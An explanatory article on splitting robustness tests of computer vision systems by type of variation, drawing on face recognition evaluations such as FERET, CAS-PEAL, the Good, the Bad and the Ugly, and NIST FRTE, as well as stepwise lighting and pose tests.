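# How to split robustness tests of AI vision systems by type of variation

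## What it means to split a robustness test by type of variation

A robustness test of a computer vision system measures how much accuracy the system loses when images change in ways that don't affect the correct answer. For example, the system should still recognize a cup when the cup is on its side, the room is dim or the camera is out of focus. Splitting the test by type of variation means building a separate set of images for each kind of change and reporting an accuracy for each, rather than pooling all the changes in one set of difficult images and reporting a single accuracy. Researchers developed much of this method in the face recognition evaluations of the 1990s, and others have since applied it to general image classifiers, models that process both images and text, and robots.

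An example with two hypothetical systems, A and B, shows why it is useful to split a robustness test by type of variation. Each system names the object in a photograph. The test contains 1,000 ordinary photographs and four more sets of 1,000 images, each set with one type of change.

| Test set | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95% | 95% |
| Unusual pose | 58% | 86% |
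| Changed lighting | 88% | 87% |
| Unfamiliar background | 90% | 61% |
| Blurred image | 84% | 86% |
| Average of the four changed sets | 80% | 80% |

A would do badly on a sorting line where objects pass the camera at every angle, and B would do badly in a device that people carry from room to room. A buyer who saw only the bottom row would not know this and would have no reason to prefer either system.

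Real systems can come close to this pattern. In *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022) tested two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. One was trained on 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures, and the other on 14 million. After both had some further training on computer-drawn objects in a standard setting, their accuracy fell by nearly the same average amount across five kinds of change, 20.1 and 20.4 percentage points. When only the background changed, the version with less training data lost 18.4 points and the version with more lost 29.9. The version with more data did slightly better on pose, size, position and lighting colour, so the averages were nearly equal.

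It is less clear how often a split reveals differences between systems with similar overall accuracy. *ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) sorted ordinary ImageNet photographs by what was unusual about them. Across 209 models, those with similar overall accuracy also had very similar accuracy on each type of photograph. Part of that agreement is unavoidable because the groups come from one test set, so a model with a perfect overall score must have a perfect score on every group. The split still revealed weaknesses that most of the models shared, including unusual texture, partly hidden objects and uncommon subtypes such as a rare breed of dog.

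There is also reason to expect hidden differences because developers normally check a network on images from the same source as its training images, and many different networks can pass that check equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce any of these networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed, the number from which a program derives its random choices. The copies scored 75.9% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, give or take 0.11 points, but these nearly equal scores left substantial doubt about how any one copy would perform on changed images. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) warns that in an underspecified setting, a high score on unfamiliar images may be an accident.

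### Factor, reference condition, stratum and severity level

A factor of variation is a property of the image, such as pose or lighting, that can change while the correct answer stays the same. The factors depend on the task. A smile is a factor in face recognition, where the answer is the person's identity, but not in expression recognition, where it determines the answer. Lighting can be a factor in expression recognition, for example in *UIBVFEDPlus-Light*, a dataset of computer-generated faces with different expressions.

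The reference condition is the undisturbed condition against which the tester measures a loss. For system A that condition is the ordinary photograph, and the loss on pose is 95 − 58 = 37 points. Ibrahim and colleagues use the most common value of each factor in the training images, such as an upright object, and acknowledge that this choice is arbitrary. A loss is hard to interpret without the reference accuracy, because a model with low reference accuracy has little accuracy to lose. In one comparison by Ibrahim and colleagues, a network called MAE had the smallest average loss of eleven models, 7.2 points, but it was right on only 21.1% of the reference images, while every other model was right on more than 71%.

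A stratum is a part of the test set whose images share one stated type of variation, or one type at one level. D'Amour and colleagues write this as a formula. Take a feature A of the images, say lighting, and one of its values a, say dim. The stratum is

D′ₐ = {(xᵢ, yᵢ) : Aᵢ = a},

that is, every image x in the test set with dim lighting, together with its correct answer y. They keep the name "stratified evaluation" for a test that sorts an existing test set in this way. When the tester instead collects new images under changed conditions, or applies a change such as noise to every image, they speak of a "shifted evaluation". The "unusual pose" row in the table could come from either procedure.

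A severity level is a numbered step of increasing change within one factor. ImageNet-C, a set of artificially degraded ImageNet photographs, has five levels (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023, *Larger is not Better*). Ibrahim and colleagues used a finer scale, with 101 evenly spaced values for pose and for each of their other numerical factors. In all these tests, changes such as fog or blur are the same whatever model is tested, unlike in adversarial tests, where someone computes a change to defeat one particular model.

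### What has to stay fixed

A drop in accuracy doesn't measure robustness if the change to the image alters the correct answer or makes it impossible to determine. For example, a handwritten 6 turned upside down looks like a 9, so a system that reads it as 9 is right. Enough blur can make a photograph unrecognizable to anyone.

Wrong labels cause a similar problem that is harder to notice. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues checked ImageNet's original labels against corrected ones and found that label accuracy varied across factors in much the same way as the best models' accuracy. Some of the models' apparent weakness on texture may therefore come from wrong labels, though the researchers offer this only as a possible explanation.

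Ideally the object or person stays the same too. If the dim photographs show different dogs from the bright ones, a fall in accuracy could come from the light or from the dogs. In the strictest arrangement, which D'Amour and colleagues call a contrastive evaluation, the tester applies each change to the same base image and compares the system's outputs within that matched set.

With people, the tester can come close to this by photographing the same faces repeatedly. For *Multi-PIE*, Gross, Matthews and colleagues (2010) photographed 337 people in up to four sessions over six months. To measure the combined effect of expression and elapsed time, they used only the 129 people who attended all four sessions. A simple matching method recognised 79.6% of the faces when both photographs came from the same session, and 59.1% when they came from consecutive sessions. A change of people cannot explain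 this 20.5-point drop, but a new haircut could, so "elapsed time" still combines several causes even in this careful design.

### Classification, identification and verification

In classification, the system picks one label from a fixed list, and its accuracy is the share of images it labels correctly. ImageNet's usual list has 1,000 labels.

*Evaluation Methods in Face Recognition* (Phillips, Grother and Micheals, 2011) sets out the standard measures for face recognition, which works by comparing images. In identification, the system tries to determine whose face an image shows. It compares the new image, called the probe, with a gallery of images of known people, computes a similarity score for each gallery image, and sorts the gallery by score. The rank-one rate is the share of probes for which the right person ranks first. If the right person ranks first for 850 of 1,000 probes, the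 rate is 85%.

That rate depends on the size of the gallery, because each extra person is someone else the system could mistake for the right one. Gross and colleagues got lower rates with all their subjects than with a group of 68. If two strata have galleries of different sizes, comparing them will therefore mix the effect of gallery size with the effect of the factor.

In this version of the task, every probe shows somebody in the gallery. When a system checks passers-by against a watch list, most of them are not on it, so the system also needs a threshold, a score below which it reports no match. Grother and Micheals, in *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002 Performance Metrics*, treat the watch list task as the general case and ordinary identification and verification as special cases.

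In verification, a person claims an identity, and the system accepts the claim if the similarity score between the probe image and the stored image is above a threshold. The verification rate is the share of same-person pairs that the system accepts. The false match rate, which older papers call the false accept rate, is the share of different-person pairs that it accepts. Suppose a test has 1,000 same-person pairs and 100,000 different-person pairs. At a threshold of 0.60, a system accepts 960 same-person pairs and 100 different-person pairs, so its verification rate is 96% and its false match rate is 0.1%. At 0.70, it accepts 900 and 10, so the rates fall to 90% and 0.01%. A verification rate is therefore hard to interpret without the false match rate at the same threshold.

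For this reason the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets a separate threshold for each algorithm. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the threshold lets through one in 100,000 different-person pairs overall, and NIST then counts the same-person pairs that fail to meet it.

A split test can use one threshold for all strata or set a new one for each. Phillips and colleagues note that in many applications nobody could readjust the threshold for every group of images. The Face Recognition Vendor Test of 2002 (FRVT 2002), a US evaluation of commercial systems, therefore included a method that set the threshold once, on the whole population, and let both the false match rate and the verification rate vary from set to set. If poor light raises the similarity scores between strangers, a fixed threshold shows the extra false matches. A threshold reset for the poorly lit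 stratum would keep the false match rate level, and the damage would appear only as a lower verification rate.

In both face tasks, a stratum consists of image pairs, and the factor is a difference between the two images in each pair. Phillips and colleagues give an example with eight photographs of each person, taken indoors and outdoors, with two expressions, on two days. Comparing a gallery of indoor images with a probe set of outdoor images, all with a neutral expression and from the first day, isolates the effect of moving outdoors. Pairing the same photographs differently isolates the effect of expression or the passage of time. The FERET evaluations of the 1990s depended on this kind of regrouping.

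### Where the images come from

Controlled photography is the most laborious source of images. For Multi-PIE, Gross and colleagues seated each person among 15 cameras and 18 flashes. Every camera took 20 pictures in 0.7 seconds, one with each flash and two without flash. The method's strength is that lighting is almost the only difference between one camera's pictures, because the face hardly moves in that time. Its weakness is limited coverage. The collection includes only people who came to the room, about 70% of them men, with an average age of 27.9, and they posed surprise and disgust on request after looking at example pictures.

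Software can produce the variations instead, by transforming existing photographs or by rendering objects from three-dimensional models. Ibrahim and colleagues took 50 models for each of 54 kinds of object, placed them against photographed backgrounds and generated about 7 million images. The tester has exact control and can show the same object in the same scene at any angle. But Wang and colleagues caution that synthetic changes may not cover the variations that occur in the real world.

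The remaining option is to label existing photographs. For ImageNet-X, trained annotators compared each of 50,000 photographs with three typical pictures of the same class and ticked whichever of 16 factors differed. The photographs show variation that actually occurs, which rendered images may not, but nobody held the other factors fixed. Annotators ticked pose for around 80% of the images, and background equally often, so most photographs belong to several strata at once. The researchers then kept one main factor per image, the one closest to the annotator's written description. This stops the strata from overlapping, but the pictures still differ in the other ways. Dogs also varied in pose more than other classes did, so accuracy on unusual poses partly reflects accuracy on dogs.

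### What the test is for

Someone who wants to diagnose a cause needs strata that each differ from the reference in one respect, even if that makes the images less realistic. Ibrahim and colleagues found that MAE, after full retraining on their objects, lost 44.7 points when the background changed, while the other models lost about 20 on average. Networks with the same architecture but a different training objective did not show this sensitivity, so the researchers concluded that the objective was the likely cause. MAE learns by reconstructing images, which may lead it to rely on backgrounds. An uncontrolled set of hard photographs could not have supported that inference.

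To compare systems, a test must give them all the same images, which their developers have not seen, and produce scores that spread out. Phillips and colleagues use the term "three bears problem" for a test that cannot rank systems because they all score near the top or near the bottom. Their remedy is to include image sets of different difficulty. A set can be useful for this even if its difficulty has several causes. NIST's current verification test likewise ranks algorithms separately by type of image. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that one new algorithm had the fourth-lowest rate of missed matches on mugshots and the fifth-lowest on border photographs.

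To predict errors in use, the tester needs images from the place of use, in the same proportions as they occur there. The largest part of FRVT 2002 used 121,589 photographs of 37,437 people from a US visa archive, so its results predict errors well for visa photographs but poorly for street cameras.

A tester who knows how common each condition is can use strata instead of such a sample. Suppose that half the images on the sorting line are ordinary and half show an unusual pose. System A would then get 76.5% right (the mean of 95 and 58) and system B 90.5%, although both average 80% in the table. The estimate is accurate only if the poses on the line are about as extreme as those in the test, and it doesn't account for objects that are both tilted and badly lit.

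## Splitting by named condition or by difficulty in face recognition

A tester can sort face photographs by what changed in them, such as the lighting, or by how hard they are for existing systems to match. US government evaluations have used both methods. The September 1996 FERET test had a separate probe set for each of several named conditions. The Good, the Bad and the Ugly, a 2011 challenge, had easy, medium and difficult sets, regardless of what made the photographs hard to match.

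### How the FERET test worked

FERET (Face Recognition Technology) was a research programme sponsored by the US Department of Defense. When it began in 1993, researchers usually tested their algorithms on their own image collections of fewer than 50 people and reported accuracy above 95%. Because the collections differed, nobody could compare the results. The programme therefore collected 14,126 images of 1,199 people, released some to developers and kept the rest for testing.

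*The FERET Evaluation Methodology for Face-Recognition Algorithms* (Phillips, Moon and colleagues, 1998) describes the September 1996 test. Each algorithm received 3,323 "target" images to treat as known faces and 3,816 "query" images to treat as unknown. It had to compute a similarity score for every pair of target and query images, about 12.7 million in all.

With these scores on file, the testers could choose a gallery and a probe set afterwards and compute the rank-one rate from the scores for those images alone, without running the algorithm again. For example, they could enlarge the gallery from 100 people to 1,000 to measure the effect of its size, or keep only the probes taken at least a year after the gallery image.

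This method works only if the score for a pair does not depend on the other images in the test. Developers had to finish training before the test began, so that no algorithm could adapt to a particular gallery. The lists contained several photographs of many people, so the testers also gave every image a random name and told the developers to treat each one as a separate face. Otherwise, an algorithm could have used information about which target images showed the same person to compute its scores.

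The testers also isolated errors in locating faces by running the test in two versions. They supplied the eye positions for each image in one version, and the algorithm had to find the face itself in the other. The difference between an algorithm's two results is an estimate of how much accuracy it loses by locating faces badly.

The images also had to be neither too easy nor too hard. Phillips, Wechsler and colleagues (1998) note in *The FERET database and evaluation procedure for face-recognition algorithms* that the right difficulty changes as algorithms improve. The first FERET test, in August 1994, had a gallery of 317 people, and the best algorithm identified 78% of the probes that differed mainly in expression. The testers concluded that they needed larger galleries and more photographs taken on different dates. By September 1996 the gallery had grown to 1,196 people, and in March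 1997 the best algorithm that located faces itself identified 95% of the expression probes.

For the earlier tests, the programme's staff also altered some photographs digitally, changing the size of the face, the illumination and the colour of people's clothes. They reversed the clothing colours to check whether algorithms were recognising the clothes instead of the face.

### Four probe sets

The published results of the September 1996 test cover four probe sets of frontal photographs:

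| Probe set | Main difference from the gallery image | Probes | People in gallery |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB | Another facial expression | 1,195 | 1,196 |
| fc | Another camera and other lighting, same day | 194 | 1,196 |
| Duplicate I | Another date | 722 | 1,196 |
| Duplicate II | Another date, at least a year later | 234 | 864 |

The names describe the main difference, but other things also changed in fc and the duplicate sets. Duplicate I includes the duplicate II probes, so almost a third of its probes were at least a year newer than their gallery image.

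FB was the easiest set and duplicate II the hardest, even though duplicate II had a smaller gallery, which normally makes identification easier. With equal galleries, the gap between the two sets would probably have been wider.

Which of the other two sets was harder depended on whether the testers used average or best scores. Averaged over the ten algorithms that received the eye positions, duplicate I was easier than fc. But the best score on fc was well above the best score on duplicate I. Suppose, for example, that three algorithms identify 80%, 20% and 20% of the fc probes, and 55%, 50% and 45% of the duplicate I probes. The average is higher on duplicate I, at 50% against 40%, while the best score is higher on fc, at 80% against 55%. This happens when a few algorithms do well under a change that makes the others do badly.

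So anyone who calls new lighting "harder" than a new date should say whether they are comparing best scores or averages. The best score is more useful to someone choosing a research problem, because it shows what existing methods can already do, while the average is more useful to someone who wants to know how the field as a whole is doing.

The ranking of algorithms also changed with the task. Phillips and colleagues found that, of the algorithms tested in September 1996, one from the MIT Media Laboratory was clearly the best at identification. In verification, no algorithm led on every probe set.

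### The same conditions with other people

In another experiment, Phillips and colleagues divided the 1,196 people in the gallery into six groups of about 200 and used the saved scores to evaluate each group as a separate test. The averages below are for the ten algorithms that received the eye positions.

| Group | Average on FB | Average on duplicate I | Duplicate I probes | Mean time between photographs |
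|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.5% | 23.8% | 143 | 9.9 months |
| 2 | 85.7% | 62.0% | 64 | 3.6 months |
| 3 | 90.4% | 64.5% | 194 | 5.4 months |
| 4 | 91.8% | 52.3% | 277 | 10.7 months |
| 5 | 84.3% | 68.7% | 44 | 3.5 months |
| 6 | 80.4% | no probes | 0 | – |

The average score ranged from 80% to 94% on FB and from 24% to 69% on duplicate I, even though the kind of probe stayed the same within each column of scores. Rankings also varied, with the University of Maryland's September 1996 algorithm placing fourth in one group on FB and last in another.

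More than the people changed between groups, although the researchers present these figures as the effect of changing the people. The testers filled the groups in the order they had collected the images, so each group came from different photography sessions, and the staff had to reassemble the equipment for every session. The time between photographs also differed.

The people in group 1 had the highest average on FB, so their faces were not unusually hard to recognise. Elapsed time does not fully explain their 23.8% on duplicate I either, because group 4 had a longer mean gap and scored more than twice as high. Something about the photographs probably contributed, such as a difference between the sessions.

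The same uncertainty applies to the four probe sets, because only some of the people in the gallery had an fc photograph or a photograph taken on another date.

### CAS-PEAL: a separate set for each change

A later Chinese collection, CAS-PEAL, extended the division by named condition. Gao, Cao and colleagues (2008), in *The CAS-PEAL Large-Scale Chinese Face Database and Baseline Evaluations*, criticise the variations in FERET as relatively simple and not systematically controlled. They built a room where they could change one condition at a time, and photographed 1,040 people there.

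Nine cameras on a semicircular arm around the chair took pictures simultaneously. Each person looked straight ahead, then up, then down, which gave 27 views in three shots. Fifteen lamps, at five horizontal angles and three heights, lit people from different directions. Some people also posed with five expressions besides a neutral one, or wore three hats and three pairs of glasses in turn. The researchers varied the background colour and the distance to the camera, and they photographed 66 people again after half a year.

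In the public version of the collection, the gallery has one ordinary photograph of each of the 1,040 people. The researchers also made nine probe sets, each limited to one main variation. Six sets contain frontal photographs and cover expression, lighting, accessories, background, distance and time. The other three cover pose, with the person looking up, straight ahead or down while the camera angle varies. Each file name records the conditions of the photograph, such as the direction of the light, so other researchers can regroup the images.

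Gao and colleagues tested four standard algorithms on the frontal sets. Lighting was the hardest condition, followed by accessories. Hats were difficult largely because they cast a shadow on the face. Even the best algorithm had very low identification rates on the pose sets, and the set with lowered heads was the hardest of these.

The researchers also used the separate sets to test four ways of correcting a photograph's brightness before matching it. For one algorithm, correcting four regions of the face separately gave the best average result, but not the best result on every probe set. Other algorithms did better with other corrections.

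In the time set, a gap of six months reduced accuracy much less than the gaps in FERET's duplicate sets. Gao and colleagues attribute this to keeping the room strictly the same between sessions, so that little besides time could change. The result is based on 66 people, and the researchers expect gaps longer than six months to matter more.

CAS-PEAL still doesn't provide a fair ranking of the conditions. The lighting set has 233 people, the accessory set 438 and the time set 66, and the accessory set includes only people who were willing to wear the hats and glasses. If groups of people differ as much as they did in FERET, some of the difference between sets could come from who is in them.

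The changes also have no common unit. A lamp 90 degrees to one side is a large change in lighting, while moving the camera from 0.8 to 1.2 metres is a modest change in distance. With gentler lamps and a camera at the far end of a corridor, the order of difficulty might have been reversed. The finding that lighting is the hardest condition therefore reflects the lamps in this room as much as lighting in general.

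### The Good, the Bad and the Ugly

Sorting by difficulty doesn't require a common unit for different conditions, because it uses the performance of existing systems as the measure. *An Introduction to the Good, the Bad, & the Ugly Face Recognition* (Phillips, Beveridge and colleagues, 2011) used this method for frontal photographs taken outside a studio. By then the best systems missed fewer than 1% of same-person pairs in studio-like photographs, at a false match rate of one in 1,000. Researchers had moved on to less controlled images but did not understand well how each factor affected accuracy, so it was hard to design a test set of a chosen difficulty from conditions alone.

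The researchers began with 9,307 frontal photographs of 570 people. Staff at the University of Notre Dame had taken them with one model of camera during a single academic year, either outdoors or in hallways with the existing light. Pose and ageing therefore had little influence, while lighting and people's everyday appearance could vary.

To measure difficulty, the researchers combined the similarity scores of three of the best systems from a US government test of 2006. Each system had its own scale, so they first converted the scores to a common one. If sₖ is the score that system k gives to a pair, the combined score is

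s = Σₖ (sₖ − medianₖ) / MADₖ.

Here medianₖ is the middle value of a sample of the system's scores, and MADₖ is the median distance of those scores from medianₖ. Subtracting the median and dividing by the MAD keeps a system that scores on a larger scale from dominating the sum.

A program then selected photographs for each person separately. For someone with twelve usable photographs, each of the three parts of the test needs two target images and two query images, which form four same-person pairs. The program picked pairs one after another to make the person's average combined score as high as possible for the Good part, as low as possible for the Ugly part, and close to that person's normal level for the Bad part. No photograph could appear in more than one set, and the two photographs in a same-person pair had to come from different days.

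This selection also controls for differences between people. All three parts contain the same 437 people, with one to four target images each, and each person has the same number of images in every part. Each part therefore has 3,297 same-person pairs and 1,173,928 different-person pairs. Unlike in the FERET groups, a gap between two parts cannot come from one part having people who are harder to recognise.

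The table gives the verification rates at a false match rate of 0.001. At that rate, a system wrongly accepts about 1,170 of the different-person pairs in each part.

| Part | Three leading systems combined | Baseline, whole face | Baseline, left eye region only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Bad | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Ugly | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

The combined systems thus accepted about 3,230 of the 3,297 same-person pairs in the Good part but only about 500 in the Ugly part. The scores of different-person pairs had similar distributions in all three parts. The Ugly part was harder because its same-person pairs scored lower, and many scored no higher than different-person pairs.

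The baseline is a simpler algorithm that the researchers supplied for others to build on. It compares the whole face and 13 regions of it, using patterns learned from other people's photographs. The rules of the challenge forbid training on any photograph of the 437 people, even one from another collection. The researchers trained another algorithm on the test's target images, and it did better than the baseline, but its performance dropped when they trained it according to the rules.

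### What difficulty sorting gains and loses

The main advantage of splitting by difficulty is that the tester needn't know in advance what makes a pair of photographs hard to match. A pair might be hard because the sun is behind the person in one photograph and the person is squinting in the other. A test with one set for lighting and one for expression could miss that combination, but a system's low score for the pair will place the pair in the difficult set. Sorting by pairs also fits the way face recognition works. Phillips and colleagues cite research by Beveridge and others which found that image quality "comes in pairs", meaning that a photograph may match well with one photograph of the person and badly with another.

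Sorting by difficulty also produces a wide spread of scores almost by design. Developers can work on the Ugly part and use the Good part to check that they have not lost accuracy on easy pairs. With named conditions, a tester may spend months photographing faces under a changed condition and then find that every system handles it well.

However, sorting photographs by difficulty does not identify the cause of the difficulty. Phillips and colleagues conclude that the parts differ because of how each face appears in the photographs. Their control supports this conclusion by ruling out differences between people, but "how a face appears" could mean shadows, expression, focus, hairstyle or some mixture. They leave identifying the factors that separate the parts to later work. A developer whose system scores 0.15 on the Ugly part therefore cannot tell from that score whether to collect more outdoor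 photographs or more smiling faces.

Wrong labels are a further risk. If a photograph carried the wrong person's name, the pairs it formed would receive low similarity scores, and the selection would tend to put them in the Ugly part. Phillips and colleagues do not report such errors, but any method that selects the cases a system gets wrong will also pick up labeling errors.

The sorting also depends on which systems' scores the researchers used. The rates of 0.98, 0.80 and 0.15 come from the same combined scores that the researchers used to sort the pairs, so they reflect the selection as well as the difficulty of the photographs. Similarly, a student will do badly on a new exam made from questions that student got wrong before, whatever the questions are about.

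The baseline is better evidence because it was not used in the sorting. Its rates fell in the same order, from 0.64 on the Good part to 0.24 on the Bad and 0.07 on the Ugly, so the difficulty was not specific to the three leading systems. But the Bad part, labeled "average difficulty", was fairly easy for the combined systems, at 18 points below the Good part and 65 above the Ugly, and very hard for the baseline, at 40 points below the Good part and 17 above the Ugly.

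The order of difficulty could be different for a newer system. Suppose the three leading systems all had trouble with strong shadows, so that many pairs with strong shadows were in the Ugly part. A later system that handled shadows well but had trouble with smiles might match those pairs easily and fail on smiling faces in the Good part. The names of the parts would no longer describe what was hard for that system, but a set of photographs labeled "strong shadows" would still be labeled correctly.

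Named sets become outdated too, though in a simpler way. Once the best algorithm identified 95% of FERET's expression probes, the set was of little use for distinguishing good algorithms from better ones. Researchers could still use it to confirm that a new system handles a change of expression.

A tester can combine the two methods by sorting pairs by difficulty and then labelling the conditions in each group. If 70% of the difficult pairs but only 20% of the easy ones paired an indoor photograph with an outdoor one, the change of setting would be a plausible cause of the difficulty. Confirming this would require a test with photographs that differed only in setting.

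### The image categories in NIST's current tests

The FERET and Good, Bad and Ugly scores are now historical. NIST still tests face recognition, but it has split its Face Recognition Vendor Test in two and moved the identity-matching tests to the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE). FRTE has a verification test, called 1:1, and an identification test, called 1:N.

Both tests use named categories, mostly according to where a photograph came from. Biometric Update, in its coverage of the verification results of March 2026, names six:

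| NIST's category | What the algorithm compares |
|---|---|
| MUGSHOT-MUGSHOT | Two police photographs |
| MUGSHOT ΔT≥12 YRS | Two police photographs taken at least 12 years apart |
| VISA-BORDER | A visa photograph and one from a border crossing |
| BORDER-BORDER | Two photographs from border crossings |
| BORDER-KIOSK | A border photograph and one from a kiosk |
| VISA Yaw≥45°-BORDER | A visa-type photograph with the head turned at least 45 degrees and a border photograph |

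The 12-year category and the turned-head category are each defined by one factor, like the sets in CAS-PEAL. The others are defined by place, which involves several factors at once. A kiosk photograph may differ from a border photograph in lighting, distance and head position. A kiosk category can help predict errors at kiosks, but it does not show which of these differences causes them.

NIST has changed its categories over time. For algorithms submitted in November 2018, it tested identification mainly on 26.6 million fairly well-controlled portraits of 12.3 million people, with smaller sets of side views, webcam images and press or amateur photographs. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) notes that the low error rates came mostly from excellent police photographs of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. Accuracy declined on webcam and uncontrolled images. In December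 2020, NIST added two sets that more closely resemble travel conditions. One represents searching a database of standard portraits with a photograph from an airport immigration lane (NIST, 2021).

An algorithm's rank can change considerably with the category. In the March 2026 results, an algorithm from the company ROC ranked fourth on police photographs but 14th when the visa photograph showed a turned head. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* (2026) reports a wider range in January for an algorithm from the company Entrust, which ranked 131st when comparing border and kiosk photographs, 146th on pairs of border photographs, and 181st on turned heads.

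The leading company also varies by condition in the identification test. In February 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*, Idemia led on police photographs with a gallery of 12 million people, matching 99.88% correctly. CloudWalk led on profile views and on the visa sets, SenseTime on webcam images, and NEC on police photographs taken at least 12 years apart. In its own summary of later results, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it ranked first in "most" of the scenarios tested, including every type of police-photograph search and the visa-border search.

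These ranks do not show how far apart the error rates now are. An algorithm could fall from fourth to 14th because it makes many more errors on turned heads, or because ten competitors are slightly better. It could also keep the same rank in two categories while making ten times as many errors in one, if every other algorithm's errors increased by the same factor. Measuring the gap requires comparing one algorithm's error rates in the two categories at the same false match rate.

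Biometric Update reports that in the March results, an algorithm from Iris ID, ranked 112th among more than 350, missed 1.08% of same-person pairs of border photographs at a false match rate of one in a million. The three leading systems of 2006, combined, missed 2% of the pairs in the Good part at a false match rate of one in 1,000. The photographs are different, so the two figures do not measure progress exactly, but a system well below the top in 2026 missed a smaller share of pairs under a limit on false matches that was 1,000 times stricter.

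## Increasing one variation step by step

A test set with a single level of change can show that a system loses accuracy, but not how much change the system tolerates. NIST's turned-head category, for example, contains heads turned by at least 45 degrees. An algorithm that does badly on it may start to fail at 20 degrees or only at 50. To find where failure starts, a tester needs a series of test sets, each further from the reference condition than the last, with everything else kept the same. This design has no standard name, but it can be described as a "stepwise degradation protocol".

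### Moving the light

Georghiades, Belhumeur and Kriegman followed this design in *From Few to Many*, where they proposed a way of recognising faces under changing light and tested it on their own collection, the Yale Face Database B. They mounted 64 flashes on a dome and photographed ten people in nine poses. They took the 64 pictures of each pose in about two seconds, so the face hardly moved between them. For the experiments, they used 45 of the flashes and divided the pictures into four subsets by the angle between the light and the camera's axis. As this angle grows, the light comes from farther to one side or above and leaves more of the face in shadow.

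Subset 1, with angles up to 12 degrees, was the reference condition. Each recognition method received the subset's seven frontal photographs of each person and then had to identify the people in the other frontal photographs.

The methods differ in how they deal with light. Correlation compares images pixel by pixel after evening out overall brightness and contrast. Eigenfaces first reduces each image to 20 numbers, and a variant leaves out the three strongest patterns of variation to try to remove the effect of lighting. The linear subspace method models how a face's shading changes as the light moves, but ignores shadows. One version of the researchers' own "illumination cone" method includes only attached shadows, which lie on parts of the face that point away from the light. Another also includes cast shadows, such as the shadow of the nose on the cheek.

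| Method | Error, subset 2 (up to 25°) | Error, subset 3 (up to 50°) | Error, subset 4 (up to 77°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.0% | 23.3% | 73.6% |
| Eigenfaces | 0.0% | 25.8% | 75.7% |
| Eigenfaces without the three strongest patterns | 0.0% | 19.2% | 66.4% |
| Linear subspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 15.0% |
| Cones with attached shadows | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.6% |
| Cones with attached and cast shadows | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

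Every method was perfect up to 25 degrees, so a test that stopped there would have shown no difference between them. Correlation was wrong on 29.1% of all 450 frontal photographs. On subset 4, its error rate was not far from the 90% expected from random guessing among ten people.

On the 140 photographs in subset 4, the model without shadows made 21 errors (15.0%), the model with attached shadows made 12 (8.6%), and the model that also included cast shadows made none. Shadows are therefore a likely cause of the linear subspace method's mistakes at wide angles, but the numbers are small, and the photographs all show the same ten people.

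Each subset covers a range of angles, 12 or 13 degrees wide for the first two subsets and 25 or 27 for the others. Correlation could therefore have started to fail anywhere between 25 and 50 degrees.

### Turning the head

Head pose is easier to test at single angles, because each camera sees the face from one direction. In *Quo vadis Face Recognition?*, Gross, Shi and Cohn (2001) tested FaceIt, a leading commercial system from Visionics, on images of 68 people, each photographed by 13 cameras at the same moment under ordinary room lighting. The table gives FaceIt's rank-one rates when the gallery contained a frontal photograph of each person.

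| Camera angle, left side | Rate | Camera angle, right side | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17° | 0.93 | 16° | 0.93 |
| 32° | 0.75 | 31° | 0.62 |
| 46° and 47° | 0.13 and 0.07 | 44° (two cameras) | 0.06 and 0.03 |
| 66° | 0.03 | 62° | 0.03 |

On the left side, accuracy fell by 7 percentage points over the first 17 degrees, 18 over the next 15, and 62 over the 14 after that. It fell by only 10 points over the last 20 degrees because it was already close to the rate for guessing among 68 people, about 0.015. Steps of nearly equal size in degrees can therefore differ greatly in difficulty.

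Testers can use such a series to check a manufacturer's claim. Visionics claimed that FaceIt could handle poses of up to 35 degrees in all directions, but at 31 and 32 degrees it failed to recognise between a quarter and two fifths of the people.

The angles need checking as well. In another version of *Quo vadis Face Recognition?*, the text gives the head rotation at the 31- and 32-degree cameras as 45 degrees, with recognition rates of 70 to 80%. The table in that version lists the correct angles and shows rates of 13% or less near 45 degrees. The mistake may come from the room's layout, since neighbouring cameras were nominally 22.5 degrees apart and two steps make 45. The text of the 2001 version has the right angle but reports rates above 90% at 32 degrees, which the table also contradicts. A reader who relied on either sentence would overestimate how far a head can turn before recognition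 fails.

### The same step from another starting point

Gross and colleagues repeated the test with each of the 13 cameras supplying the gallery. With the gallery at 46 degrees, the rate was only 0.28 for probes at 32 degrees, just 14 degrees away. With a frontal gallery, the rate had been 0.93 for probes turned 17 degrees.

The direction of the step matters too. With the gallery image at 32 degrees, a probe 15 degrees closer to the front scored 0.78, and a probe 14 degrees closer to profile scored 0.29. A label such as "15 degrees from the gallery image" would put both probes in the same severity level.

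Part of the reason is probably that a turning head hides some of the face. A frontal photograph and one from a slight angle share many features, such as both eyes and both cheeks, but a photograph near profile hides most of one side. Failure to detect the face is a less likely explanation, because the researchers checked the eye positions by hand.

The researchers also tried a gallery with three photographs of each person, one frontal and one from about 32 degrees on each side. FaceIt then did about as well on each probe as it had with the best of the three photographs alone. For a system like this, the useful measure is the difference in angle between the probe and the most suitable gallery photograph, so a report needs to include the angles of the gallery photographs as well as the angle of the probe.

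### Does expression have an order?

A head must pass through 20 degrees to reach 40, so angles come with an order. Facial expressions may not. Gross and colleagues also used the AR database, which has photographs of 116 people with several expressions. With a neutral photograph of each person in the gallery, they obtained these rank-one rates for FaceIt and for an algorithm from MIT that had done well in the FERET test of 1996:

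| System | Smile | Anger | Scream |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceIt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| MIT | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.41 |

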